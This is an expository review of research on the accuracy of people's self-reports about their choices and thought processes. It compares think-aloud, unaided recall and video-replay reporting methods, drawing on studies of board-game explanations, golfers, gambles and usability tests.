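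Shoppers usually looked at the stockings from left to right. Suppose a shopper follows the rule "if this pair is at least as good as the last one, prefer it". Since all the pairs are identical, she prefers each new pair to the last and ends up choosing the one on the far right. Position affects only the order in which she looks, so she is right to say that she judged quality and to deny that she chose by position. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that Thursday unconsciously influenced that choice.

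This is a good objection to calling position an unconscious influence, though nobody asked the shoppers whether they had used such a rule. Even if they had, their reports would still be inadequate. A shop owner who wanted to know why the right-hand pair sold best, and heard only about its quality, would draw the wrong conclusion and order more of it.

Newell and Shanks also cite later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did, and conclude that there is little convincing evidence for unconscious influences in the areas of decision making they review. Dijksterhuis, van Knippenberg, Holland and Veling (2014) call Newell and Shanks's selection of studies biased. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that poor measures of awareness limit the evidence for unconscious influences, but think Newell and Shanks understate how much evidence there is.

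### When people know how they chose

The most detailed evidence in favour of self-reports comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people reported how much each attribute had counted in their choices.

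To check these reports, the researchers worked out from the choices themselves how much weight each person gave to each attribute. In the standard model, a person multiplies each attribute's value by its weight and adds up the results. Take two homes that differ only in size and kitchen:

| | Size | Kitchen | Total if size counts 0.75 and kitchen 0.20 | Total if size counts 0.20 and kitchen 0.75 |
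|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.695 | 0.255 |
| Home B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.575 | 0.850 |

Someone who cares more about size than kitchens picks a larger home over one with a better kitchen. After 100 such choices, a computer can find the weights on each attribute that best fit the person's decisions. Morris and colleagues also allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute, and found that only 40 percent of people used the full calculation.

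The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Excluding the many people who relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, lowered these figures only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about their shortcuts. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly reported which ones they had and hadn't used, compared with the 17 percent expected from guessing. When the researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted a much lower correlation for the weights, 0.44 on average.

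Morris and colleagues then ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. They showed each new participant all the choices one original participant had made, and paid them according to how well they worked out that person's weights and shortcuts. These observers had more to go on than the outsiders in the job applicant study, who had seen no file and no choices. They still did worse than the people who had made the choices, with correlations lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

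Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's, and these reports meet that standard. They may still not come from introspection, because a person may know that she has always hated small homes and infer from that how much weight she gives to size. Morris and colleagues can't rule out that such inferences are the whole explanation, but they think it unlikely because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

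The task was also favourable to self-reports. The researchers laid out the attributes in a table, told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and gave them plenty of practice with 100 similar choices. Real decisions seldom offer these conditions. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) had 471 people choose between foods described by nine attributes and found that only 12.9 percent had top stated priorities that matched those implied by their choices. But each person made only 27 choices, and Morris and colleagues needed many more to measure weights accurately, so some of the mismatch may be measurement error.

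These findings are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. People accurately reported what influenced them when the influences were in front of them and they had reason to think about them, but not when the influence was something like position or a memorized word, which they either ignored or didn't connect with their choice. A woman who deliberated over whether to explain the trading rule before the building rule can probably say why she decided as she did, but her reason for starting with the cards is less reliable.

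### From a good story to a sense of understanding

A person who has rebuilt her reasons might also overrate her understanding, if a coherent account feels like evidence that she knew what she was doing. Fischhoff and Beyth come closest to describing how. They point out that a person can judge how well she understands events by how much they surprise her, since someone who understood them perfectly would never be surprised. If she gave an event a 30 percent chance and, after it happens, remembers giving it 50, she will remember being less surprised than she was and may conclude that she understood more. They present this as speculation and say nobody had established the causal link.

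Nisbett and Wilson also predicted that people would feel certain about their reasons when the possible causes were few, noticeable and plausible, even if those causes had no influence. They described what a test should find but didn't run one. They pointed out that people rarely get feedback on such beliefs. Someone who blames stress for his insomnia, and then sleeps well in the most stressful week of his life, can decide that the stress must have exhausted him.

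Other results show that feeling sure of one's account is a poor guide to its accuracy. Of the people who missed every swapped photograph, 84 percent said they would have noticed a switch. In the study by Morris and colleagues, people who scored higher on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight did not report their weights more accurately. These researchers studied how well people know their own choices. They did not ask people to rate their understanding of a device, a rule or a system before or after giving reasons, so their experiments don't directly test whether a coherent account inflates such ratings.

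Explaining their own conduct may not make people less confident that they understand it. People who try to explain how a zipper works usually lower their ratings of how well they understand it, and they may get stuck and notice that their explanation is incomplete. But a person explaining why she did something can always supply a reason, so she may never notice that anything is missing.

Her reasons for teaching the game as she did are also not evidence that she knows its rules. The story would raise her rating of how well she understands the trading rule only if she took a well-planned lesson as a sign that she understood the game. To test this directly, researchers could have people teach a game, then randomly assign them either to explain why they taught it as they did or to list what they did in order. Everyone would then rate their understanding of the rules and take a test on them.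 If those who gave reasons rated themselves higher but scored no better, the story would be the likely cause of the higher ratings.

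## How a replay session works

When people explain what they did, they often fill gaps in their memory with plausible reasons. Researchers try to reduce these gaps with replay-cued reports, in which a person watches a recording of the task. The recording can remind her of things she had forgotten, but it also gives her new material for coming up with plausible reasons, since anyone watching it could guess why she acted as she did. Which of these happens more depends partly on how the researcher runs the session.

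Researchers at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld have used replay with people who had just explained a board game. *Variations in explainers' gesture deixis in explanations* (Lazarov and Grimminger, 2024) analysed explanations of the game Deep Sea Adventure. *Adding Why to What?* (Terfloth, Schaffer and colleagues, 2023) used Quarto!, in which players try to line up four pieces that share a feature, and each player chooses the piece the opponent must place. The two groups ran their replay sessions differently at almost every step.

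### Recording the task and choosing a view

A screen recording suits computer tasks. It shows every click and the program's response, but not where the person was looking, or whether she stopped because she was confused or because the phone rang. A camera in the room captures faces, hands and posture. Lazarov and Grimminger recorded each pair from six angles and played back the view from the side, so explainers saw themselves roughly as a third person in the room would have.

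In the 1990s, the psychologists Mary Omodei and Jim McLennan studied competitive orienteers, who race across country with a map and compass. The runners wore small video cameras on their heads and later commented on the footage. A runner watching the footage sees the fork in the path rather than herself hesitating in front of it, so she has less reason to judge her performance as a spectator would. But the camera follows her head, not her eyes, so the footage may not show a glance at the map.

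An eye tracker can fill that gap by adding a moving mark to the recording to show where the person was looking. *Uncovering video-based learning processes* (2026) reports that replays with this mark drew out more information than the other kinds of verbal report it compared. The mark may also suggest thoughts the person never had. Someone who sees that her eyes rested on a word for two seconds may say she was puzzling over it, when she was thinking about something else.

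### Waiting, playing and pausing

Terfloth and colleagues started the replay as soon as they could, so that explainers would answer before their thoughts had passed from short-term to long-term memory. Under Ericsson and Simon's model of memory, this can't have worked, because thoughts stay in short-term memory only briefly and the explanations lasted more than seven minutes on average. By the time the video started, most of the explainers' thoughts were either in long-term memory or lost. Starting the replay promptly is still sensible, because people keep forgetting what they have stored.

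Some sports researchers wait much longer. *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes* (Whitehead, Taylor and Polman, 2015) cites interviews with expert volleyball players two to five days after a match. It also cites a study in which athletes, three days after a competition, underestimated how strong their unpleasant feelings had been.

Playing the whole recording shows a person what led up to each moment, but it takes as long as the task did. Lazarov and Grimminger's sessions averaged almost 27 minutes, and each of the eight explainers they analysed had taught three people and watched all three recordings. Short clips take less time but leave out that context.

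Somebody also has to decide when to pause, and Lazarov and Grimminger left this to the participants. They asked explainers to comment whenever they recognized how well the listener understood, using the terms understanding, partial understanding, non-understanding and misunderstanding. Listeners did the same for their own understanding. Letting participants choose avoids steering them towards particular moments, but it makes silence hard to interpret. An explainer who says nothing for two minutes may have thought everything was clear or had no opinion.

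Terfloth and colleagues chose the moments themselves. While a pair talked, researchers followed a livestream in another room and noted scenes in which, for example, someone misunderstood, corrected something or checked the other person's understanding. They then watched the whole recording with the explainer, stopping at those scenes. Stopping the recording gets people to comment on moments they might have passed over. But something had visibly happened in each scene, so the answers are a poor guide to what explainers think the rest of the time. Pausing may also make the explainer think she needs to justify what she did there. Whitehead and colleagues avoided selecting eventful moments by choosing at random which holes to ask golfers about.

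### One moment, two questions

The wording of the question can change the answer. In this invented example, the woman who taught her friend a board game watches a video of herself explaining the trading rule. In the video, she tells him he can trade with anyone, stops for four seconds while he looks down at the cards, and then repeats the rule more slowly. The researcher stops the video there and asks one of two questions.

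| Question | Her answer | How a coder might classify it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "What, if anything, were you thinking here?" | "I'd lost my place. I couldn't remember if you can trade when it isn't your turn." | Doubt about her own knowledge |
| Leading: "Did you slow down because you saw he was confused?" | "Yes, he looked lost, so I went over it again." | Response to the listener's needs |

The neutral question allows her to say that she was thinking nothing in particular. The leading question suggests a reason and presupposes that he was confused. She can see on the screen that he was looking down, so she can agree without remembering anything. Her answer may still be true, but everything in it came from the question and the picture. Her first answer included a doubt about when the rules allow a trade, which came from neither, so it is better evidence of what she remembers. It is also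 more useful to a researcher comparing her account with her rating of how well she understood the rule.

Finally, somebody transcribes the answers and sorts them into categories. In Lazarov and Grimminger's study, one coder assigned the explainers' comments to the four levels of understanding. This included colloquial comments, such as a German phrase for something making "click". Another coder repeated the work for a tenth of the data, and their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.85. Kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

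kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who agree on 90 percent of comments, and would have agreed on 35 percent by luck, have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35), or about 0.85. A high kappa means the coders read the comments alike, but it is no evidence that the comments are true. Both coders would put "he looked lost" in the same category whether the woman had noticed his face at the time or only on the video.

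### What a recording can bring back

A recording is most useful for establishing what happened. The woman may recall that she explained trading before building, hesitated for a moment, and then answered a question from her friend. The video shows the actual order, how long she hesitated, and whether he asked anything. It may also remind her of small actions she had forgotten, such as picking up a card and putting it back.

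These details can also help her remember her thoughts. Without them, she may recall a similar thought from another occasion, perhaps the last time she taught this game. Seeing herself stop partway through this explanation makes her more likely to recall the doubt she had then, provided she stored it in memory.

Replay can't bring back anything a participant never attended to. If she began with the cards because they were on top of the box, the video may show them there, but she can only infer that this influenced her. Replay also can't restore a thought she lost before storing it. She may also fail to recall a stored thought if nothing on the screen is connected with it. For example, a listener who nodded in the right places while planning dinner will look attentive in the video, which may not remind him of the planning.

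### What a recording can add

The woman now knows that her friend went on to make a legal trade, and hindsight bias may lead her to remember expecting it. How much people know about the outcome depends on when they watch the replay. In Lazarov and Grimminger's study, the pairs played the game before the replay, so the explainers judged their listeners' understanding after seeing them play. In Terfloth and colleagues' study, the explainers watched the replay before anyone played.

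Playing first probably helps people judge how well the listener understood, since a wrong move can expose a misunderstanding, but replaying first gives a better record of what the explainer believed while explaining. To learn both, a researcher could ask the explainer at each pause what she thought then and, separately, what she thinks now, though she may find it hard to keep the two answers apart.

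People watching a recording of themselves can also easily interpret their own behaviour as they would a stranger's. *Gaze as Evidence for Common Grounding* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) offers a possible example. The study examined where people looked in the Deep Sea Adventure recordings, using 807 judgments from 26 pairs. Both people tended to look more at the table and less at each other around moments that participants labelled as understood. The link was clearest in the explainers' judgments, though the difference between explainers and listeners was not reliable. The explainers may have noticed where the listener was looking, but the recordings can't show whether they did so during the explanation or only when they watched the video.

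People may also find it embarrassing to watch their own mistakes. They might say nothing about a mistake, which is easy when they decide where to pause, or say that they did it on purpose. Even without an audience, people tend to remember their successes better than their failures. In a study that Whitehead and colleagues cite, students correctly recalled 89 percent of their A grades from high school but only 29 percent of their Ds. A video makes a mistake harder to forget, but people can still explain it away.

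### Three projects on explaining a board game

Lazarov and Grimminger wanted to know whether explainers point less once they think the listener has understood. The explainers had to start without the game on the table, so they pointed to where its parts would be. Lazarov and Grimminger analysed this part of 24 explanations, which lasted seven minutes on average. Watching the recordings, the explainers reported the following levels of understanding:

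| Level | Number of reports | Explanations with at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 89 | 18 |
| Partial understanding | 58 | 17 |
| Non-understanding | 61 | 24 |
| Misunderstanding | 18 | 9 |

The last column shows each total divided by the average that Lazarov and Grimminger give. Explainers reported non-understanding in every explanation, but in six of the 24 they never reported understanding. It is unlikely that six listeners understood nothing. The explainers probably found trouble more worth mentioning than success, so anyone who used such reports to measure listeners' understanding would underestimate it.

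Contrary to Lazarov and Grimminger's prediction, explainers pointed about as much after reporting understanding as after reporting non-understanding. They pointed less after reporting partial understanding or misunderstanding. These comparisons depend on when the explainers chose to comment, because the researchers counted the gestures between one comment and the next. Another limit, which Lazarov and Grimminger acknowledge, is that they used only the explainers' reports and did not look at how the listeners behaved or which part of the game the pair was discussing.

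Li and colleagues found 135 places where the listener and the explainer both seemed to have commented on the same moment. In 44 of them, one person labelled the moment as understood and the other did not. They therefore agreed about two-thirds of the time, compared with roughly half if they had chosen labels at random but used "understood" just as often. When Li and colleagues compared all four labels, only 58 pairs matched. Some of the disagreement may come from timing, because the paired comments were typically more than four seconds apart. It is also unclear whom to believe when the two disagree. The listener knows more about what she was thinking, but if she has misunderstood a rule, the explainer may be the only one who can tell.

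Terfloth and colleagues studied why explainers said what they did. They distinguished between describing the pieces, board and rules of Quarto! and explaining why these matter to a player, as in strategy. Most explainers began with the pieces and rules. In ten scenes from the start of explanations, explainers gave 28 reasons for doing so, 26 of which concerned their own plan for the explanation. For example, one thought the listener should know the components before hearing how the game progresses. In ten scenes where the explainer had moved on to why things matter, nine of the 17 reasons concerned what the listener needed to know.

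These accounts are believable, but most people would say that a game's pieces should be introduced first, whether or not they remembered thinking it. In two of the opening scenes, the listener expressed a need to know something, and the explainers did not mention this even though it would have been an obvious reason to give. That is a small sign that they weren't simply reading reasons off the video. Terfloth and colleagues could analyse only ten of their 20 replays, mainly because they had no reliable technical set-up until halfway through the study. They also leave open whether their findings from Quarto! apply to more complex things.

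Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues (2024), in *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations*, studied how nine explainers' beliefs about the listener changed. They interviewed each explainer before and after the explanation and then replayed selected scenes, 50 in all. Before meeting the listener, explainers relied on what they thought people generally know about board games. During the explanation, they formed firmer beliefs, drawing increasingly on the listener's questions and remarks. Of their statements about what the listener knew, the share about why things matter in the game rose from 18 percent in scenes from the start to 26 percent in the middle and 31 percent at the end. Schaffer and colleagues caution that they counted repeated statements each time, so these figures don't show how many different things explainers had in mind.

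The explainers often said that they had finished although the listener still had gaps in her knowledge. They may well have believed at the time that there were gaps, but in the replay they were asked which aspects of Quarto! the listener did not know yet, and this wording implies that there were some. They had also just answered general questions about what the listener understood, and may have repeated those answers when they saw the scenes. Schaffer and colleagues found that explainers' early beliefs about the listener's knowledge matched what they had covered so far. This suggests that explainers keep track of what they have said, but a listener can hear a rule without understanding it.

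Lazarov and colleagues also describe a third project, in which researchers used replay to follow how a person's understanding develops and distinguished between mechanistic and functional explanations. The four labels in the Deep Sea Adventure study can't capture this distinction, since a listener may mark a rule as understood in either sense.

### Checking recall against reports made at the time

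These studies had no record of what people were thinking during the explanation. A researcher can get at least a partial record by asking for one report during the task and another afterwards. Pereira, Ayers-Glassey and colleagues (*Attention in hindsight*, 2023) did this with people watching a video lecture. They asked viewers at intervals how engaged they were. Later they showed them short clips from the lecture and asked how engaged they had been when they first saw each one. Across four experiments, the recalled ratings rose and fell much as the original ones had.

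The match held for different lectures and when the clips appeared out of order. Changing the order makes it harder for people to rely on the assumption that their attention faded as the lecture went on.

The clips showed the lecture, not the viewer, so she could not infer her attention from her face or posture. Other explanations are harder to exclude. A viewer who has already rated her attention may remember the rating instead of the experience. She may also find a clip dull and conclude that she was bored the first time, and she would often be right. In either case, her rating could be accurate even if she didn't remember what she was thinking.

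*Capturing Dynamic Fluctuations in Remembered Momentary Attentional States* describes two similar experiments with online lectures. In one, 102 people rated how engaged they were, and their recalled and original ratings again rose and fell together. In the other, 97 people rated how much their minds had wandered, and the two sets of ratings matched only for the less engaging videos. One possible reason is that a clip doesn't remind people of what else they were thinking about, though they may be able to guess how much their minds wandered if the video was dull.

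Whitehead and colleagues compared people's accounts of their thoughts, which is closer to the usual purpose of a replay session. Six experienced golfers played six holes and explained their thoughts aloud before and after each shot. The researchers interviewed them ten minutes, 24 hours and 48 hours later, each time about two different holes. They sorted everything the golfers said into themes, such as wind or choice of club, and compared the two accounts of the same holes.

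| Interview after | Average number of themes while playing | Average number of themes in the interview | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 37.5 | 35.3 | 41% |
| 24 hours | 41.0 | 36.0 | 38% |
| 48 hours | 51.2 | 37.2 | 40% |

When interviewed after ten minutes, the golfers mentioned about as many themes as they had while playing, but fewer than half were the same. A researcher with only the interviews could not have noticed that anything was missing. The golfers said less about their score and about what they did before a shot, such as taking a practice swing or cleaning the ball.

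The overlap did not fall over the next two days, which suggests that most of the mismatch arose within ten minutes or had little to do with forgetting. The questions may explain part of the mismatch, because the interviewers asked which club the golfer had used and why, and whether anything in the environment had affected the shot, but did not ask about cleaning the ball. Coding may also explain part of it, because two coders agreed on only 71 percent of the sample they both coded.

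What the golfers said on the course is also an imperfect standard, because the researchers had told them to explain their thoughts. In an earlier putting experiment by Whitehead and colleagues, players told to do this spoke an average of 385 words and talked more about planning than players told only to say what they were thinking, who averaged 141 words. Some of what the six golfers said while playing may therefore have been reasons they produced for the researcher and soon forgot.

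In the interviews that Whitehead and colleagues call cued recall, the cues were questions about a particular hole rather than a video. A golfer who watched a video of herself cleaning the ball would probably have mentioned doing it, but we can't tell from the experiment whether she would also have remembered more of what she was thinking.

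## Thinking aloud, unaided recall and replay compared

The golfers who explained their shots on the course and again in an interview gave two accounts that shared only about 40 percent of their themes. Neither account was obviously better. Other researchers have compared thinking aloud, unaided recall and replay more directly by giving people similar tasks and varying how they report.

### When talking changes the task

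In 2011, Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best published a meta-analysis that pooled earlier studies to test whether thinking aloud changes performance. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, report that it covered 94 studies. People who only said what was going through their minds performed about as well as people who worked in silence. Those who also had to explain their thoughts or give other further information performed better than the silent groups. Willis and McDonald (2016), in *Retrospective protocols in usability testing*, add that even plain thinking aloud made people slower.

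These results fit Ericsson and Simon's model. Better performance is still a problem for a researcher who wants to know how people normally think, because the reports may describe more careful planning than people would otherwise do.

Thinking aloud can also affect performance on a particular task or in a particular group even if its average effect is zero. Double and Birney describe an experiment in which older adults took Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test of picture puzzles. Those who thought aloud gained an average of 11 IQ points, although nobody had asked them to explain anything. Younger adults gained nothing, and thinking aloud made no difference on three other tasks, including mental multiplication. The researchers suspected that talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but found no evidence for this.

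Thinking aloud may be harder in some jobs than during a laboratory puzzle. In *Demands on cognitive processing*, Earl, Mavin and Soo (2017) studied pilots in a flight simulator, using reports given both during the task and afterwards. They concluded that thinking aloud during complex tasks can, under some conditions, interfere with the thinking the task requires and so compromise safety. This was a case study, so it can't show how often this happens. But it is plausible that extra speech would interfere, because pilots already have to talk and listen as part of their work.

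### Four tasks and four ways of reporting

Russo and colleagues compared thinking aloud with three kinds of retrospective report on the same four tasks. Each of their 24 students attended five two-hour sessions. They practised every kind of report on a number puzzle in the first session, then worked on a different type of problem in each of the other four: mental sums, five-letter anagrams, patterns from Raven's test, or choices between two gambles. They earned five cents for every correct answer.

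The gambles required arithmetic. In one problem, students had to pick which had the higher average payoff, a 32 percent chance of winning $6.90 or a 54 percent chance of winning $4.30. The answer is the 54 percent chance, which averages $2.32, against $2.21 for the other. Multiplying this out is tedious, and a student may be tempted to guess.

Each student did one task in silence without reporting anything and one while thinking aloud. On the other two tasks, students worked in silence and reported their thoughts straight after each problem. For one of these tasks, every student reported with a replay of their eye movements, laid over the original problem. For the other, half saw only the answer they had given, and half saw the original problem again.

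Thinking aloud made students more accurate on the gambles (by 20 percentage points) and less accurate on the sums (by 14). Russo and colleagues found no reliable effect when they averaged over all four tasks, because the gain on the gambles roughly offset the loss on the sums. The same could happen in a meta-analysis, so an average effect near zero is compatible with large effects on individual tasks.

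Students also took longer when they talked. The typical time for a correct answer rose from 14.2 to 20.4 seconds for anagrams and from 33.8 to 41.2 seconds for gambles. It rose by about 7 percent for the sums and patterns, but this increase was too small to be reliable.

Russo and colleagues suggest that students took more care over the gambles because someone was listening. Alone, they might have skipped the multiplication, but they may not have wanted to be heard guessing. That would explain why they became both slower and more accurate. The researchers attribute the results for the sums to the load on short-term memory that Ericsson and Simon had warned about. They call both explanations speculative and tested neither.

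The experiment also had few participants. For each task, six students worked in silence and six others thought aloud, each doing 45 scored problems. The 20-point gain on the gambles is therefore a difference between two groups of six. The 270 answers from each group give a good estimate of how those students performed, but a much rougher one of how thinking aloud would affect other people.

### Expecting to report later

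Russo and colleagues found that accuracy changed in the retrospective conditions too, mostly in the same direction as when students thought aloud. The students worked in silence, but they knew that a report would follow every problem, so they may have tried harder. They may also have memorized a few steps to have something to say.

Willis and McDonald had the same difficulty in a study of 24 people who looked up information on museum websites. Some reported their thoughts after each task and others only once, at the end. Since everyone worked in silence, Willis and McDonald expected no difference in performance. But those who reported after each task worked more slowly, clicked more and made more errors. They also said more about what they had done, why, and what they had expected.

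Willis and McDonald had a good reason to try reporting after each task. Someone who has just done six similar tasks on one website may describe what she generally does there instead of what she did on the third task. Reporting sooner should reduce such mix-ups, but it also repeatedly reminds her that she will have to describe what she did. A researcher can avoid these reminders by asking for a report unexpectedly, but only once with each person.

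### What students left out and what they may have added

Russo and colleagues also counted what the students said. They coded 448 reports, and the table gives the average number of statements per problem.

| Task | While thinking aloud | Afterwards, seeing only the answer | Afterwards, seeing the problem | Afterwards, seeing the problem and eye movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 10.1 | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.7 |
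| Anagrams | 13.2 | under 5 | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| Gambles | 9.7 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 11.5 |
| Patterns | 17.7 | 4.6 | 10.3 | 15.0 |

On every task, students who saw only their answer said less than students who thought aloud, from 25 percent less for the sums to 74 percent less for the patterns. Russo and colleagues treat these reports as the cleanest measure of forgetting, because an answer gives a person little help in working out how she reached it. The students forgot this within moments of finishing a problem that had taken less than a minute.

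On the sums, students who saw only the answer made 82 percent fewer statements about the early steps, but only 30 percent fewer about the final ones. On the gambles, they made about half as many statements about early steps and no fewer about final ones. On the anagrams and patterns, they left out most statements of both kinds. For arithmetic, at least, unaided recall seems to preserve a person's conclusions better than the steps that led to them.

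Students who saw the original sum again made 13.3 statements, compared with 10.1 for those thinking aloud, an increase of 32 percent ((13.3 − 10.1) ÷ 10.1 = 0.32). The more detailed counts are consistent with this, since statements about early steps rose from 3.6 to 5.2 while those about final steps stayed at 1.2. In their discussion, Russo and colleagues call the difference a 32 percent decrease. This is almost certainly a slip, and an increase supports their argument about invention better than a decrease would.

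An increase is suspicious because people can't remember more thoughts than they had. A student who sees the sum 347 + 285 + 169 again can say that seven and five make twelve, and nine more makes twenty-one. She may remember thinking this, or she may simply be adding the column again. If she sees only the total, 801, she can't work out the steps by arithmetic. Students who saw only the total reported an average of just 0.6 early steps.

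The increase doesn't prove that students invented anything. Students keeping track of partial totals may stop talking for a few seconds, so their reports while thinking aloud may have left out steps they did take. Seeing the numbers again may also have brought back real memories. The figure of 13.3 comes from just three people, because only half of the students gave this kind of report, each on a single task. Still, Russo and colleagues have a sensible reason for advising against showing the problem again to people who could easily work out the steps afresh.

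The eye-movement replays produced about as many statements as thinking aloud did. But Russo and colleagues warn readers to treat the replay reports sceptically, because they had asked students to "explain why you looked where you looked" as well as to say what they had been thinking. They call the request for reasons improper, since it invites people to theorize about themselves. Students who saw the replay after choosing between gambles mentioned a strategy about once in every two reports, while students thinking aloud almost never did. The replay group may have remembered a strategy, or they may have come up with one because the researchers asked for reasons.

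Seeing where they had looked also did little to help the students recall what they had noticed. On the patterns, students thinking aloud made 6.9 statements per problem about what they saw. Those watching their eye movements made 1.2, only slightly more than the 0.7 made by those who saw only their answer. A student who sees a mark move over a triangle may remember looking at it but not what she noticed about it.

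### Which kinds of thought a replay brings out

Russo and colleagues' wording makes it hard to separate the effect of the replay from the effect of asking why. *Uncovering the problem-solving process* (Van Gog, Paas and colleagues, 2005) compared the methods in a study of 26 people who looked for faults in simulated electrical circuits. Each person did two tasks with each method. The replay showed the circuit on the screen, overlaid with the person's eye and mouse movements and key presses.

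The researchers sorted what people said into four types of information. In *Uncovering the problem-solving process to design effective worked examples*, van Gog (2006) explains that "why" meant the use of principles from the subject area and "how" meant the use of strategies. "Metacognitive" information is about a person's awareness of her own thinking. The examples in this table are invented. The last two columns compare each method with unaided recall.

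| Type | Example | Thinking aloud | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | "I'm closing this switch." | More | More |
| Why | "With a break here, no current can flow." | More | No reliable difference |
| How | "I'll test one branch at a time." | More | More |
| Metacognitive | "I'm not sure I checked that lamp." | No reliable difference | More |

In van Gog's study, people gave fewer principles and strategies from unaided recall than when thinking aloud. Earlier research had led van Gog to expect the opposite, because people reporting afterwards no longer had to do the task at the same time. So the common advice to use thinking aloud for actions and later reports for reasons doesn't hold for every task.

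Replay improved on unaided recall for every type except the principles. This exception is relevant to research on mechanistic understanding because people use the principles to work out how a circuit behaves. The recording showed which switch a person had closed and which lamp she had looked at, but it could not show her that she had been thinking about current. The lack of a reliable difference may also mean that 26 people were too few to detect one.

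The extra statements about actions are easier to explain. Someone who sees the pointer close a switch can say that she closed it, whether or not she remembers doing so. A coder will count her statement, which is true but adds nothing to the recording. The extra metacognitive statements are more promising because the recording doesn't show doubt directly. But a person who watches herself check the same lamp twice might infer, rather than remember, that she had been unsure.

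The method people prefer may depend on their skill. When Van Gog looked separately at the five most and five least expert participants, the less expert ones tended to dislike thinking aloud and prefer the replay. Ten people are too few to settle the matter, but the dislike makes sense because beginners have the least attention to spare for talking.

*Uncovering video-based learning processes* moved the comparison from solving problems to learning from videos. Its 26 students watched three videos and reported on each with a different method, in varying orders. The replay with a gaze mark drew out the most information. This result didn't reliably depend on how much the students said they already knew about the topic.

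If the videos had narration, thinking aloud was at a disadvantage in this experiment, because students would have had to talk over the explanation they were trying to follow. Van Gog, Brand-Gruwel and colleagues (2008) had already pointed out in *Uncovering cognitive processes* that thinking aloud is hard to use when a task contains sound. The replay also let students see the lesson again. They may have understood something the second time that they had missed the first, then reported the thought as if they had had it originally, so a richer report could come from better memory or from further learning.

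It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the gaze mark and how much from the recording itself. *Enhancing Retrospective Think-Aloud Protocols with Eye-Gaze data* compared replay with and without the mark among people using educational software, and concluded that adding it made their reports more precise and reduced reconstruction. In tests of other products, Hertzum describes one comparison in which the mark helped people recall details of their behaviour and helped evaluators find more problems, and another in which it made no difference to the problems they found. The mark can establish where someone was looking, but it is harder to show that it reduces reconstruction, because that requires an independent way to tell reconstructed thoughts from remembered ones.

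### Twenty-nine usability studies

Usability researchers have compared these methods more often than anyone else, since they need to decide how to run their tests. Hertzum's meta-analysis combined 29 studies containing 42 comparisons of thinking aloud with reports given afterwards, some with a recording and some without.

Of the 24 measures that Hertzum combined, only time on task differed reliably. People who thought aloud took 0.43 standard deviations longer (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.64). In one study, people took about 26 minutes while thinking aloud and 21.5 minutes in silence. They completed about the same proportion of tasks either way, and evaluators found about as many problems with the product.

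Sessions with a later report often take longer overall, because people have to do the task and then talk about it. In a test of a healthcare system, thinking aloud took 50 minutes in total, while working in silence and then commenting on a video took 87. But some researchers used quicker ways of prompting recall, and the difference in total time, when combined across studies, was too uncertain to be reliable.

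Hertzum also reports that explanations and descriptions of problems make up a larger share of what people say when they report afterwards. The average difference is very large, at 1.27 standard deviations, but the confidence interval runs from −1.31 to 3.85, so the data are compatible with an even larger difference, no difference, or a large difference in the opposite direction.

Hertzum still calls the difference probable, arguing that a large average effect may matter in practice even when there are too few studies to make it statistically reliable. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the difference, but the four studies behind the average disagree. In two of them, the share of explanations and problem descriptions was much larger afterwards (44 percent against 14, and 50 against 29). In the other two, it was about a third with either method.

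The design of the studies may explain some of this disagreement. According to Willis and McDonald, the two that found a large difference had combined thinking aloud and later reporting in the same test. Someone who has already said "now I'm typing my name" has little reason to say it again afterwards. If she leaves out such routine descriptions, explanations will make up a larger share of her later report, even if she doesn't give any more of them.

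Shares can also mislead because they can rise while the number of statements they represent falls. In the study where the share rose from 14 to 44 percent, people made an average of 156 statements while thinking aloud and 31 afterwards. That works out at roughly 22 explanations or descriptions of problems while thinking aloud and 14 afterwards. A researcher would have had fewer explanations to work with in the later reports, though they would have been easier to spot.

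The total amount people said varied even more. In this study, they said five times as much while thinking aloud as they did afterwards, but in another they said about four times as much afterwards. The task, the recording and the instructions must matter a great deal to produce such different results, so a general figure for how much each method yields would not be much use.

### Saying more and being right

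Most of these comparisons count statements. A higher count can mean that people remembered more of their thoughts, described more of what they saw on the screen, or made more up. The sums in Russo and colleagues' experiment give reason for caution, because the method with the highest count also produced the extra statements that look most doubtful.

Counts still have some use. When students who see only their answers mention a quarter as many things as students who think aloud, they have almost certainly left something out. But to find out whether the statements they did make are true, a researcher needs something to check them against.

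In 2006, Zhiwei Guan and colleagues compared the screen elements that people mentioned after a task with the ones their eye movements showed they had looked at during it. Hertzum reports that 88 percent of what people said matched. In 9 percent, people inserted other elements among the ones they had looked at, and in 3 percent they mentioned elements they had not looked at. Hertzum and others cite these figures as evidence that retrospective reports are accurate.

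Guan's results are good evidence that people rarely claim to have looked at something they never saw. But if a shopper says, "I looked at the price and clicked on the red shoes because they seemed cheap," an eye tracker can confirm that she looked at both, but not that the shoes seemed cheap to her or that this was why she clicked. Willis and McDonald note that about a third of what Guan's participants said was explanation, and the 88 percent figure doesn't show whether the reasons they gave were accurate.

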